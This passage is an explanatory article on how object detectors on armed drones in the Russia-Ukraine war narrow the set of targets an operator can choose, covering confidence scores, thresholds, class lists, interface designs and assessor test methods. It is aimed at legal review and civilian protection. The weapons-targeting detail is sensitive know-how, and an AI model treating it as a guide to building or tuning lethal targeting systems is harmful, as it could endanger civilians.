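# How an onboard object detector limits which targets a weapon operator can choose

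## How video becomes a set of selectable targets

An object detector is a program, trained on labelled pictures, that finds things in an image and draws a rectangle around each one. Phone cameras use detectors to find faces. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, armed drones use them to find vehicles and people. The detector runs on the drone's video, so the drone's operator sees rectangles already drawn around some of the objects and picks one. The drone then keeps that object in view and, on many models, flies the last stretch to it without further steering from the operator.

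In *Smart weapons*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes much the same division of work and adds that a human operator makes the final decision on selecting and engaging a target. Even if this is accurate for every strike, it leaves open who selects the target when the operator can pick only objects that the detector has already marked. A legal reviewer or test officer cannot settle that question just by watching the operator, because the answer depends partly on what the software did before any rectangle appeared.

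### What the operator sees

Published footage shows roughly what the operator sees. Euromaidan Press's *They evolve* (2024) describes a test video that the Ukrainian drone maker Wild Hornets released in April 2024. People's silhouettes appeared in green, and the one in the crosshairs turned red once the drone began to track it. By late 2025 such displays were becoming routine. In strike videos from the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard, green boxes surround the potential targets, according to an analysis by the German newspaper Bild relayed in OSINTUkraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025).

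Some screens also show text about each target. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone with no connection to Wild Hornets, gives its operator prompts about the type of each detected target, and the operator decides which to engage, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. In a video that Forces News describes, the label on a target changes from "Manual" to "Unknown" to "Veh Arm", for vehicle armour. James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, reviewed drone footage of this kind. He writes in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* that the computing may happen on the drone or in the control station, depending on the system. Where it happens makes little difference to the operator's choice.

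### From camera frame to box

In an invented road scene, a drone films ten objects. Six are military objectives, which a force may lawfully attack because they contribute to military action and destroying them offers an advantage. These are four army trucks, an armoured vehicle under camouflage netting and a vehicle carrying a radar. The other four are civilian: two vans, an ambulance and a bus. Three of the army trucks stand close to the civilian vehicles, and the fourth stands apart from them.

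Video is a series of still images, called frames, and the detector processes them one at a time. Whether it can find an object depends first on how large the object appears in the frame. A truck that fills a third of the frame gives the detector plenty of detail, but the same truck far down the road may be only a few pixels wide. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) put the range of target recognition at about one kilometre. FPV drones, small craft that a pilot steers using the view from the nose camera, may have a shorter range. In May 2025 a Ukrainian developer said their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

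The detector turns each frame into a list of detections. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, lays a grid over the image and uses one pass through a neural network to predict where the objects are and what they are. Each detection has a box, which is the rectangle around the object, a class, which is the object's type, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The class always comes from a fixed class list, such as truck, tank and person.

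In the road scene the class list has no entry for the radar vehicle, so no detection can ever carry its name.

The score needs some care, because it looks like a probability and people read it as one. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives it as a product:

score = P(class, given an object) × P(object) × IoU

IoU stands for "intersection over union", the area that the predicted box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that do not touch. In the field there is no true box to compare with, so the network estimates the whole product. If the three parts are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, the score is only 0.54, even though each part is fairly high. The operator cannot tell from the single number on the screen whether a low score means that the spot may be empty, that the object's type is doubtful, or only that its edges are hard to place,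 for example because of netting.

A score of 0.54 also doesn't mean that 54 of every 100 boxes with that score are right. *BleedOrigin* (2025) tested several YOLO detectors on locating the source of a bleed in surgical video. They had almost no accuracy at the default setting, which drops everything that scores under 0.25, and gave usable results only when the setting was lowered to 0.01. The detectors had been finding the right places, but with scores so low that the default setting deleted them. Bleeding tissue looks very different from trucks on a road, so the size of the effect may differ, but the result shows that a score has no fixed meaning until someone has checked it against the kind of scene in question.

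That default setting is a threshold. The software discards any detection with a lower score, so the operator never sees it. There is no agreed value for the threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection* (2025) uses 0.5, twice the default in the surgical work, and describes 0.5 as common practice. Raising the threshold removes false boxes but also some true ones.

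A detector often draws several slightly different boxes around one truck. A step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box among those that overlap heavily and deletes the rest. This usually removes only duplicates, but two trucks parked nose to tail can overlap enough in the picture for one to lose its box.

Tracking then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that the boxes round a truck in successive frames count as the same object. Without this, the boxes would flicker and the operator would have trouble picking a moving vehicle. Trackers can also be limited in how many objects they follow. InternetUA's *Новий штучний інтелект для дронів відстежує до 16 цілей без допомоги оператора* (2026) describes an onboard system for reconnaissance drones, made by the American company Teledyne FLIR, that detects and classifies objects on the ground and follows up to 16 at once.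 It could follow all ten objects on the invented road but might not be able to follow everything at a busy junction.

What survives all this goes to the display.

### From the pick to the impact

The operator picks a box, for instance by bringing the crosshairs onto it, and the drone locks on. Separate software then tracks the appearance of the chosen patch of image and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. This is the main reason armies want the technology. CSIS found that automating the last stretch of the flight raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.

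*Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a 2026 trial of this step, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence ran with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Each drone flew two kilometres and had to acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, then hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. To pass, a manufacturer needed two hits in at most three attempts, and six of the seven passed. That is much better than the developer's complaint from the year before would suggest. But the scenario had only one target, so the pilot had nothing to choose between.

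Lock-on can also fail after the operator has chosen a suitable target. The Institute for the Study of War mentions footage from January 2024 of a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often still fly the final attack by hand because they hit more often that way.

Some weapons can select a target without an operator. An Azov officer said that the unit's drones can recognise a type of target and attack it on their own, but that its policy is to leave the decision to the operator (Altman, 2026, *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*). Ukrainian investigators believe that Russia has gone further. They think onboard software was choosing the final target of a small Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July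 2026 and killed three civilians, according to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, December 2026) lists Russian designs that can find, select and strike targets without an operator. When such a weapon strikes, it is clear that no person chose the individual target, but it is harder to say who chose it when the drone still requires an operator to select one.

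### How widely forces use such drones

AI-guided drones were rare two years ago. Kyiv contracted for nearly two million drones in 2024, and only about 10,000 of them definitely used AI guidance, according to a study by Kateryna Bondar cited in Breaking Defense (2025). In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

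By August 2026 the Ukrainian ministry counted more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use against Russian targets and more than 200 companies making AI drones (LB.ua, 2026, *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems*). The ministry wants the technology on every drone at the front and says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but it does not give the starting number. The most solid figure is for a single model, the Hornet. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source for more than 10,000 used in about three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says drones, with or without AI, make about 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

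None of these figures shows how many drones limit their operators to choosing from machine-drawn boxes. "AI guidance" may mean only lock-on, which needs no detector because the software can follow any patch of the image that a pilot points at. The use of AI on attack drones has clearly grown very fast, but public sources don't show how often it narrows the operator's choice.

### The candidate set and its upper limit

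Call the boxes that the operator can select at a given moment the candidate set. Leaving aside merged duplicates and any further display filters, it contains every detection that meets two conditions: its class is on the class list, and its score reaches the threshold. In a closed interface, a design in which only machine-drawn boxes can be selected, the operator chooses from this set or declines to attack. (An open interface also lets the operator mark something by hand.)

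Recall and precision measure how good the set is. Recall is the share of relevant objects present that the detector boxes, and precision is the share of its boxes that contain a relevant object. Suppose the detector boxes the four army trucks on the invented road and one of the vans, which it mislabels as a truck. It has boxed four of the six military objectives, so recall is 4/6, or about 0.67. Four of its five boxes contain a military objective, so precision is 4/5, or 0.8.

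An assessor should ask which objects a quoted figure counts as relevant and which it counts as boxed. Developers normally test a detector only on the classes it was trained to detect. The radar vehicle then doesn't count as a miss, and recall on the same road rises to 4/5. Developers also need a rule for when a box is correct. *An Optimized YOLOv5 Based Approach For Real-time Vehicle Detection At Road Intersections* (2025) requires an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box and notes that both measures change with this threshold.

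The limit on the operator follows from a line of probability. For any one object,

P(selected) = P(boxed) × P(selected, if boxed) + P(not boxed) × P(selected, if not boxed)

In a closed interface the last factor is zero, because the operator cannot pick an object that has no box. That leaves P(boxed) multiplied by a number no greater than 1, so the chance that the operator selects an object cannot exceed the chance that the detector boxes it. If the detector boxes the armoured vehicle under its netting on three passes out of ten, and the operator picks it nine times in ten when it is boxed, the operator selects it on 27% of passes. More training or experience could raise that to 30% at most.

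Lowering the detection threshold does not always make many more targets selectable. In *Adaptive Distance Detection and Adaptive Instance Segmentation* (2026), a YOLO detector reached a recall of only 0.64 with the threshold at zero, so it missed more than a third of the objects even when no detection was discarded for a low score. That detector was weak and was not a military one. The nearest public figure for a military system is the Ukrainian ministry's statement that its Avengers software detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in video streams. Avengers searches many drones' feeds over a network, and the ministry does not say how it arrived at the number, so 70% is at most a rough indication of how an onboard detector might perform.

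Developers usually measure recall on single images, but an operator watches many frames and needs the box in only some of them. Misses are not independent across those frames. The netting that hides the armoured vehicle in one frame also hides it in the next, and the radar vehicle's absence from the class list affects every frame. If misses were independent, a detector with a recall of 0.64 would miss an object in five consecutive frames less than once in a hundred times. The limit on the operator's choice therefore depends on the share of passes on which an object has a box for long enough to be picked, and single-image recall is a poor substitute for that figure.

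Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the Ukrainian ministry's AI centre, told LB.ua in *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026) that the AI gives recommendations that inform a human's final decision. This description fits an open interface well, because the operator can do something other than what the AI recommends. In a closed interface, the operator's only alternative is to hold off.

The operator can still decline to strike, so the detector limits which objects can be attacked without forcing an attack on any of them. If it labels the ambulance as a truck, the operator can still see an ambulance and leave it alone. But the operator cannot select an objective that the detector misses, even after refusing every other box. If the detector boxes three trucks and misses the fourth, which stands apart, an operator who would have chosen the fourth can only strike one of the three beside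 the civilian vehicles or not strike at all.

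## Checking whether the operator can select anything outside the boxes

An assessor should first check whether the operator can mark a target that the detector has missed, because misses matter most when the operator has no other way to mark it. If the operator of the drone over the invented road can mark the radar vehicle by hand, the vehicle's absence from the class list only adds some time and effort.

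Besides open and closed interfaces, public accounts describe a point-adjusting design, in which the operator marks a spot and the software then moves the mark to an object it recognises. A drone may offer more than one of these three designs, depending on its mode. The public evidence doesn't show which designs several well-known systems have.

### Drawing a box round anything in view

The Bolt-M, a small armed quadcopter from the American company Anduril, is the clearest example of a design that lets the operator select targets outside the detector's boxes. The operator can draw a box around any target visible to the drone's daylight and infrared camera, according to TWZ's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective* (2024). The drone then follows that target, and the operator can switch to another if a new threat appears. A still from Anduril's video shows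 a selected target on the control screen.

Anduril (2024) calls this "target-agnostic object tracking", meaning that the tracker can follow an object without identifying it. Anduril leaves the operator four decisions: where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. Dan Leighton, an Anduril manager, repeated these four in TWZ's *Inside Anduril's Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program* (2026), after the US Marine Corps had tested the Bolt-M for 13 months and ordered more than 600.

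Nearly all of this evidence comes from the manufacturer. The order suggests that the Marines were satisfied with the drone as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how often the tracker gets and keeps a lock when a Marine draws a box around an unfamiliar object. "Target-agnostic" describes which objects the tracker will accept, but the tracker may still hold some of them better than others.

Other companies also advertise this freedom. In *Latent field tactical suite* (2026), a sales sheet for tracking software, Latent AI promises that the operator can follow any object, "known or unknown", and contrasts this with trackers that lock to a class. The claim is advertising, but it suggests that class-locked trackers are common enough to be worth competing against.

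Some open designs have no detector limiting the operator's choice. CSIS describes VGI-9, a targeting module that drone manufacturers called one of the most widely used. The pilot watches live video with an enlarged picture in one corner, confirms the target by eye and locks onto a chosen point. CSIS mentions no machine-drawn boxes.

### Picking from boxes the machine has drawn

A single clip of an operator locking onto an object that has no box would prove that the interface lets operators select targets outside the boxes. Even many clips of operators picking boxed objects can hardly prove that the interface prevents this, because those operators may never have needed to select anything else.

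The Wild Hornets test video has this problem. Green outlines appeared in a mode labelled PREPARE, and the chosen one turned red when the pilot switched to TRACKING. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests FPV Drone with Target Detection, Lock-On, and Tracking System* infers from the video that the software most likely finds and follows targets automatically but that the pilot can lock on manually. That could mean the pilot can lock onto whatever is under the crosshairs, which would make the interface open, or that the pilot only decides when to lock onto a green outline.

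The Azov strike videos are better attested, but they also leave unclear whether the operator can select anything outside the boxes. A Ukrainian source involved in deploying drones confirmed to Bild that the footage was genuine. Bild's analysis, as OSINTUkraine relays it, mentions purple boxes around "pre-recognized" targets as well as the green ones. A box turns red once the operator approves an attack with the cursor, and the operator can also set priorities among several tracked objects. The account does not explain what makes a target purple or what happens when the operator puts the cursor on a vehicle that has no box, though someone with access to the controls could probably find out in a few minutes.

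Even less is public about the Hornet, although Ukraine has used it heavily against Russian supply routes in 2026. To avoid giving Russia new information, Militarnyi based its account of the drone on open sources and Russian analyses of wreckage. Wreckage can show which computer the drone carried, but it reveals little about what an operator can do at the controls. Rozouvan describes a system for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement" of targets, which, taken literally, would not need an operator to pick a target.

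The best hint comes from the Bumblebee, a quadcopter by the same manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy. A source close to the company told Janes (2026) that the Bumblebee's AI identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from", and that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection. This suggests that the operator can choose only from the targets the AI identifies, but the source was stressing that a human chooses and may have had no reason to mention manual marking.

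Ukraine's defence ministry has described how AI works on its mid-range strike drones, without naming models. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, an operator flies the drone to a set area, where the onboard system takes over and assigns a tracking marker by itself once it recognises a valid target. The reported description includes no step at which a person marks or approves anything. This seems to conflict with the ministry's statement elsewhere that a human makes the final decision, unless an operator confirms the marker over a radio link. A reviewer should ask for the exact sequence, including what the drone does if nobody responds.

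DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reports that the software on the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, can identify targets itself, and that the pilot confirms the software's selection before the drone flies on alone. If the software proposes one target at a time, the pilot can only accept or refuse it. DW's account relies on what the crew said, because the mission its reporter joined ended early in bad weather.

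The HX-2 pilot, call sign Black, added that crews normally fly towards a target that reconnaissance pilots have already found. In that case people have chosen the target before the detector picks it up. The assessor needs to know whether the HX-2 pilot can still attack that target if the detector fails to box it or proposes the vehicle next to it, which DW doesn't report. Black said that the system cannot detect whether a target has already been destroyed, so crews may well have reason to choose a different target from the one it proposes.

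TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, seems to combine open and closed designs. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in a zoomed part of the picture and flipped a switch. The software then put a red square around the truck, and a neural network kept refining its edges. That looks open, since the pilot found the truck before the software marked it. Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, summarises a later report in Le Monde that lists three modes: green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting and blue for an enhanced neural-network mode against armour. The module may therefore be open in green and closed in blue. Neither account covers what happens when the pilot flips the switch over an object the network doesn't recognise.

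Even with a closed interface, an FPV pilot may be able to attack an object the detector has missed by steering the drone into it by hand. This takes skill and a radio link that lasts almost to impact, and it is much less likely to succeed than automated guidance. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10–15% of the time and that very skilled pilots reach 30–50%.

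### Marking a point that the software then moves

A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described the point-adjusting design to Reuters. According to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), his guidance system has a "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and so on from its training. He said that if he sets a point two or three kilometres from a car during the approach, the system will adjust to the car.

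That is one pilot's brief description, and the distances are puzzling. CSIS puts recognition at two kilometres in the best conditions, so the software could hardly recognise a car three kilometres away. Mex may have meant that he sets the point early and the software corrects it as the drone gets closer. Reuters doesn't name the system, but his brigade, the 58th, appears to be the one that has flown TFL-1 since March 2025, according to Litnarovych in *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*. However, TFL-1 doesn't fit his description well, because it takes over only in the final 500 metres.

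The adjustment is convenient for a pilot who wants to hit a car, but dangerous when the pilot wants to hit something the detector can't recognise. Suppose the radar vehicle on the invented road stands beside the ambulance, and the detector misclassifies the ambulance as a truck. When the operator marks the radar vehicle, the software finds no recognised object at that spot and moves the mark to the ambulance. The drone then flies at the ambulance, even though the operator picked a military objective. A closed interface would have refused the radar vehicle and left the operator to hold off.

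Nobody has reported Mex's system doing this. Whether it could do so depends on how far the mark can move, whether the pilot sees it move and whether the pilot can cancel. If the software adjusts the mark after jamming has cut the video, the pilot won't see the change. An assessor should ask the manufacturer about these points and then test the answers on a range, because an interface that adjusts the pilot's chosen point seems to allow free selection if the assessor watches only what the pilot does.

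### When an open interface is closed in practice

An operator may have a control for selecting targets outside the boxes and still never get to use it, partly because of distance. According to CSIS, recognition range has increased from 300 metres to about one kilometre. ZIR, a Ukrainian module that detects targets automatically, locks onto them from a kilometre away. A person watching a small, grainy picture may recognise nothing at that distance. In October 2026, Мартищенко's report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quoted an enthusiastic comment that you may not even see the target, but the AI sees it from a kilometre away and is already putting a square on it.

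An operator in that position can select boxed objects early, but can select anything else only once the drone is close enough for a human to recognise it. By then the radio link may be failing. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to about 200–300 metres.

An operator may have little time to select a target that the detector has not boxed. In a hypothetical example, a drone flies at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres per second, towards a vehicle whose jammer cuts the link at 300 metres. If the detector boxes the vehicle at one kilometre, the operator has 700 metres of flight, or about 25 seconds, to select it. If the detector does not box the vehicle and the operator first recognises it at 400 metres, only 100 metres remain, or less than four seconds. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, which would use up most of that time.

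The time pressure on the operator varies by drone. A quadcopter can stop and wait. Janes reported in July 2026 that the Bumblebee has a mode that holds it in place while the operator tries to get a lock. The Bolt-M can stay up for about 40 minutes and watch a target from a distance. On FPV drones with the poor cameras that a Ukrainian developer complained of in 2025, the pilot may well recognise a vehicle before the software does. An assessor should measure the distances at which the operator and the software each recognise a target, using the actual camera and display of the system under review.

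Manual marking is even harder when the target is moving. A truck doing 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in a delay of two to three seconds. The operator sees where the truck was, so unless the software allows for the delay, a hand-drawn box may land on empty road behind it. A detector running on the drone avoids much of this problem because its box moves with the truck and the operator only has to select the box.

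Even if the operator can lock onto a target manually, the lock may not hold. Teledyne FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones* describes tracking modules that cost $100 or less and typically follow a patch of image by its contrast. Obstructions, cluttered backgrounds and sharp manoeuvres by the target easily disrupt them. The company is developing a "push-to-learn" function that would let an operator mark a target on the fly while the software learns its appearance. Teledyne FLIR sells a more expensive alternative and gives no failure rates, so this is weak evidence about any particular module. Latent AI, also a vendor, promises persistent tracking of unknown objects. The weakness of contrast tracking is still plausible, and operators who lose a few hand-marked targets may reasonably stop trying to mark them.

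Training can have the same effect. CSIS found that people can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Operators can learn to pick boxes in that time, but they may not have time to practise marking a half-hidden vehicle by hand over a poor link. An operator who has never done this on a range is unlikely to try it for the first time in combat. Boxes may also draw attention away from the rest of the picture, an effect experimenters have measured directly.

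### Testing whether manual marking works

A better check is to ask operators to engage objects that the detector does not box, and to record how often they succeed and how long they take. This is more informative than asking the manufacturer whether the operator can mark a target by hand, because the manufacturer can too easily say yes. The results estimate the last factor in the earlier formula, the chance that the operator selects an object that has no box. That chance could be almost anything, even if the interface nominally lets operators select such objects.

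The test can use drones without warheads, or recorded flights in a simulator if the simulator reproduces the real delay and picture quality. Some of the test objects should be missing from the class list, which is easy to arrange for a detector with few classes, such as a Ukrainian module that has only seven. Others should be on the list but hard to detect, such as a truck under netting. The assessor should check the display on every run and set aside any run in which a box appeared. The same operators should also engage boxed objects, so that their general skill doesn't distort the result.

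The test operators should resemble the people who will use the weapon, since a manufacturer's demonstration pilot may succeed where a soldier with a day's training fails. Leighton told TWZ that the Bolt-M trials included people pulled "literally from the stock room" to see how hard the drone was to fly, and that approach makes sense here too.

Each run should use realistic ranges, delays and movement, and some should include a cut in the link. Testers should record how long each success takes, because a slow one may be useless. The invented results below use the timings from the jamming example, with 25 seconds available for a boxed truck and four for the radar vehicle.

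| Result in 30 attempts | Boxed truck | Radar vehicle, no box |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on the intended object | 28 | 21 |
| Lock on some other object | 0 | 4 |
| No lock | 2 | 5 |
| Median time to correct lock | 3 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Correct lock within the time available | 28 | 2 |

With unlimited time, operators mark the radar vehicle in 70% of attempts, and the manufacturer could fairly call the interface open. Within four seconds they manage it in about 7%, so for someone judging how the weapon will behave near a jammer, the interface is nearly closed. The four locks on other objects need to be checked separately, since the operator's hand could have slipped or the software could have moved the mark.

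The formula also applies to the armoured vehicle under netting, which has no box on seven passes in ten. If manual marking succeeds on 70% of those passes, the operator's chance of selecting the vehicle rises from 27% to 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 76%. If it succeeds on only 7%, the chance rises to about 32%.

Even these figures probably overstate how much manual marking would add in combat, because the assessor has told the operator which object to engage. In combat, the operator has to notice it first. The test results are therefore close to the most that manual marking can add.

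An interface that adjusts the operator's chosen point needs extra test runs. The assessor should place an object the detector doesn't recognize beside one it does, ask the operator to mark the unrecognized one, and record where the mark ends up. Repeating this with the unrecognized object on its own shows whether the software rejects the mark, keeps it or searches further away. In some runs, the assessor should cut the link just after the operator marks the target, because nobody would then see the mark move.

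If the weapon has several modes, as TFL-1 does, the assessor should repeat the test in each mode that units may use. The assessor should also repeat it after any software update that changes the detector or the controls.

Results from a small number of attempts can be badly misleading. Velhan reports that all of the first ten TFL-1 launches in one unit's trial hit their targets, while a pilot in another brigade said roughly half of its first 20 strikes succeeded. The conditions surely differed, but chance alone makes ten a weak sample. If all *n* independent attempts succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/*n*) at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 74% for ten attempts and about 90% for 30. Similarly, 30 failures out of 30 would not prove that an interface prevents manual marking, since the true success rate could still be nearly 10%. Only the design documents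 or the software itself can show that manual marking is impossible.

An investigator arriving after a strike usually cannot test this on the original equipment. The recorded video may still show whether the struck object had a box at the moment of selection. If it had no box, either the operator could mark objects by hand or the software moved the mark. If it had one, the investigator should ask for the same unit's other recordings and check them for strikes on objects without boxes.

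## Checking what the class list includes and leaves out

Once an assessor knows how freely the operator can select objects outside the boxes, they need the class list and the labelling instructions. The instructions told the people who marked up the training pictures what to count as each class. The assessor needs both because a class name alone doesn't show, for example, whether "truck" includes pickups.

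### What can happen to an object on the road

A detector can draw a box around an object and label it correctly, draw a box but label it as a similar-looking class, or draw no box at all. Suppose the detector over the invented road has four classes: truck, van, armoured vehicle and person.

| Object | Own class on the list? | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Four army trucks | Yes | Truck |
| Armoured vehicle under netting | Yes | Armoured vehicle, if the detector finds it |
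| Radar vehicle | No | Truck, or no box |
| Two civilian vans | Yes | Van |
| Ambulance | No | Van |
| Bus | No | Van or truck, or no box |

The wrong labels come partly from the arithmetic. In some versions of YOLO, the class probabilities for a detected object must add up to 1:

P(truck) + P(van) + P(armoured vehicle) + P(person) = 1

There is no term for "radar vehicle" or "none of these", so the network must divide all the probability among four wrong answers. A radar on a truck chassis looks mostly like a truck, so "truck" might get 0.7. If the network estimates a 0.6 chance that an object is present and an expected overlap of 0.8, the score is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.34. The operator sees a detection labeled "truck" if the threshold is 0.25, but no detection if it is 0.5. Many newer detectors score each class separately, which allows all four scores to be low, but an unlisted vehicle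 that shares most of its visible features with a truck can still get a high score for "truck".

If the detector mislabels the radar vehicle as a truck, the operator can at least select it. Mislabeling the ambulance as a van is more dangerous, because the operator might have reason to attack a van.

Correct labels don't solve the problem either. Suppose the detector finds the armoured vehicle and leaves the radar vehicle and the bus without boxes. The operator then has eight boxes, five of them around military objectives, so precision is 5/8, or about 0.63. A developer who checks only whether the labels are right would count seven of the eight as correct and report 0.88. The second figure is higher because it includes the two civilian vans, which the detector labelled correctly but which are not military objectives.

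The developer could delete "van" from the class list. The detector would then stop drawing boxes around some vans and would probably label others as trucks. The deletion would also remove the class for vans full of soldiers.

### The lists on real weapons

Published descriptions of ZIR, the Ukrainian module that locks on from up to a kilometre away, leave it unclear exactly which classes it recognises. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Developers Develop AI-Driven Automatic Guidance System for Kamikaze Drones* gives the number of target types as seven but lists eight: infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. Two of these may share a class. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian company develops AI for UAVs that automatically detects and strikes targets* (2024) lists "vehicles" instead of "cars", and Online.ua's *A company from Ukraine presented AI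 for controlling combat drones* lists "road transport".

These are probably different translations of one word, but a class for cars might miss the ambulance, while a class for road transport would include ambulances, buses and nearly everything else on wheels. No version of the list includes a protected class. Minivans are presumably listed because soldiers travel in them too. A reviewer should get the list from the software, not from a press account.

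The classes ZIR can recognise also depend on distance. Militarnyi gives a recognition range of 150 to 800 metres, depending on the type of target. If the shortest figure is for infantry, which seems likely because people are small, the module could recognise a truck at 700 metres but not the people standing around it. If the module really can lock on from a kilometre away, it may do so before it can recognise the object.

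The accounts also differ on whether the operator or the system picks among several tracked targets. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system capable of recognizing seven types* (2024) reports that the operator picks, but the developers told Online.ua that the system can "choose the priority one".

Another Ukrainian drone, the ARCZ08X, has a similarly short class list. UNITED24 Media reports that its developers were training it to recognise tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and "logistics", meaning supply trucks and similar vehicles. A planned mode would let the operator choose among the targets it detects. "Logistics" is an odd class for a camera-based detector because it describes a vehicle's purpose, and a camera shows a truck's shape but usually not whether it carries ammunition or food.

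Short lists result from the limited chips that drones carry. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that the models fit on these chips. Shared data may make companies' lists similar. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives companies access to five million labelled battlefield frames, and it names tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aircraft such as Shahed drones as the targets. It doesn't mention ambulances or civilians, but its description may be incomplete.

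Some systems let the operator change the list. DevDroid, a Ukrainian maker of armed ground robots, offers one detection mode for people and another for military vehicles, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms*. It also offers a mode that alerts the operator when anything in the picture moves. On the invented road, the people mode would box none of the ten vehicles. The vehicle mode might box all six military objectives but would not box a family walking past them. The movement mode would alert the operator to the family and to any moving vehicle, but not to a parked radar vehicle.

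The detector's mode matters even when nobody fires. Litnarovych reports in *No Hiding for Russian Troops as Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain AI Vision* that a wide-angle camera on the DevDroid robot helps operators identify areas free of hostile presence. But if the detector is in people mode, a screen with no detections doesn't show that an area is free of vehicles. An investigator should find out which mode was on, because changing it can produce a quite different set of candidate targets from the same scene.

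### The lists in public datasets

Developers often take a detector already trained on a public dataset and retrain it for their own purpose. They also use public datasets to compare detectors. Five well-known datasets differ widely in what they contain, but none has a class for ambulances, medics or protected emblems.

| Dataset | Images | Nearest classes for an ambulance | Classes for people |
|---|---|---|---|
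| COCO | Everyday photographs | Car, truck, bus | Person |
| VisDrone | Drone footage, largely urban | Van | Pedestrian, people |
| HIT-UAV | Thermal images from drones | Car, other vehicle | Person |
| DOTA | Satellite and aerial images | Small vehicle, large vehicle | None |
| xView | Satellite images | Passenger vehicle, several kinds of truck | None |

A longer class list is not always better for this purpose. Many of COCO's 80 classes are household objects, animals and food. xView has 60 classes, including flatbed trucks and trucks carrying liquids, but none for people, so a detector that kept its list could distinguish several types of truck but would never mark the driver.

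Class names can also mislead. In DOTA and xView, "storage tank" means an industrial container. VisDrone's two classes for people separate them by posture, not by kind of person. A "pedestrian" is standing or walking, and "people" covers everyone else.

### Why "person" says little about who may be attacked

Under the law of war, whether a force may attack someone depends on that person's status and conduct, but a detector's class describes only appearance. A detector with the class "person" can give the same label to a rifleman, a farmer, a medic and a soldier with raised hands. The class name "infantry" sounds more precise, but it still means only that the person resembles the soldiers in the training pictures, and a wounded soldier resembles them very closely.

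Posture helps only a little in identifying people who are wounded or surrendering. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) propose that drones use ordinary and thermal cameras to recognise these people, but note that the software would have to tell them from soldiers lying in wait, who are not protected. From above, a wounded man on the ground and a man in an ambush may look nearly the same.

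Equipment is an unreliable guide too. McLaughlin's *Gunning for an edge* (2023) quotes the ethics researcher Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken on the difficulty of software that labels something a gun when it may be a camera with a big lens. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* points out that aid workers often travel in organised convoys and in armoured vehicles. A detector working as its developer intended can therefore label an aid agency's armoured car an "armoured vehicle".

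Hinck and colleagues also consider marking fighters instead of protected people. Every hand-held weapon would carry a radio tag, and an attacking system would treat anyone without a tag as protected. This would cover the farmer, who carries no emblem. But every manufacturer would have to fit tags, and every army would have to add them to its existing weapons. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme's feasibility depends on whether all nations take part. An army would also have a reason to remove the tags, since they would expose its soldiers to attack.

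### Showing protected objects

A more practical remedy is to add protected classes to the list. The detector would draw a box labeled "medical" around the ambulance, and the software would block any attempt to select it.

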